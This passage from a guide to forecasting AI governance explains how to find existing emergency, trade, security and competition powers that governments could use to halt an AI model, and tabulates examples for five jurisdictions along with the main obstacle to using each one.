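The fourth step is the easiest to skip, because the relevant law may have nothing to do with technology policy. A useful way to search is to imagine a minister who wants to stop a model tonight and ask which officials could act without a new vote. Laws on trade, national security, emergencies, foreign investment and competition are good places to look. For each power, the forecaster should check how quickly officials can use it, how vague its limits are and whether a court could suspend the decision. These examples show the kind of power to look for:

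| Jurisdiction | Existing power | Main obstacle to using it on a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Urgent interim orders in competition cases | The Commission needs signs of a competition breach |
| US | Presidential control of communications facilities under a 1934 act | It requires war or a threat of war |
| UK | Blocking or reversing acquisitions under a 2021 national security act | It covers changes of control, not ordinary releases |
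| China | Licences under the 2020 Export Control Law | It covers exports, not domestic services |
| Japan | Licences for sensitive technology under a 1949 foreign trade act | Remote use may not count as a transfer of technology |

Most of these powers would probably never stop a model, so a forecaster should not give each one a large probability. As with the June order, the search helps more to predict which of them officials would use than whether officials would act.
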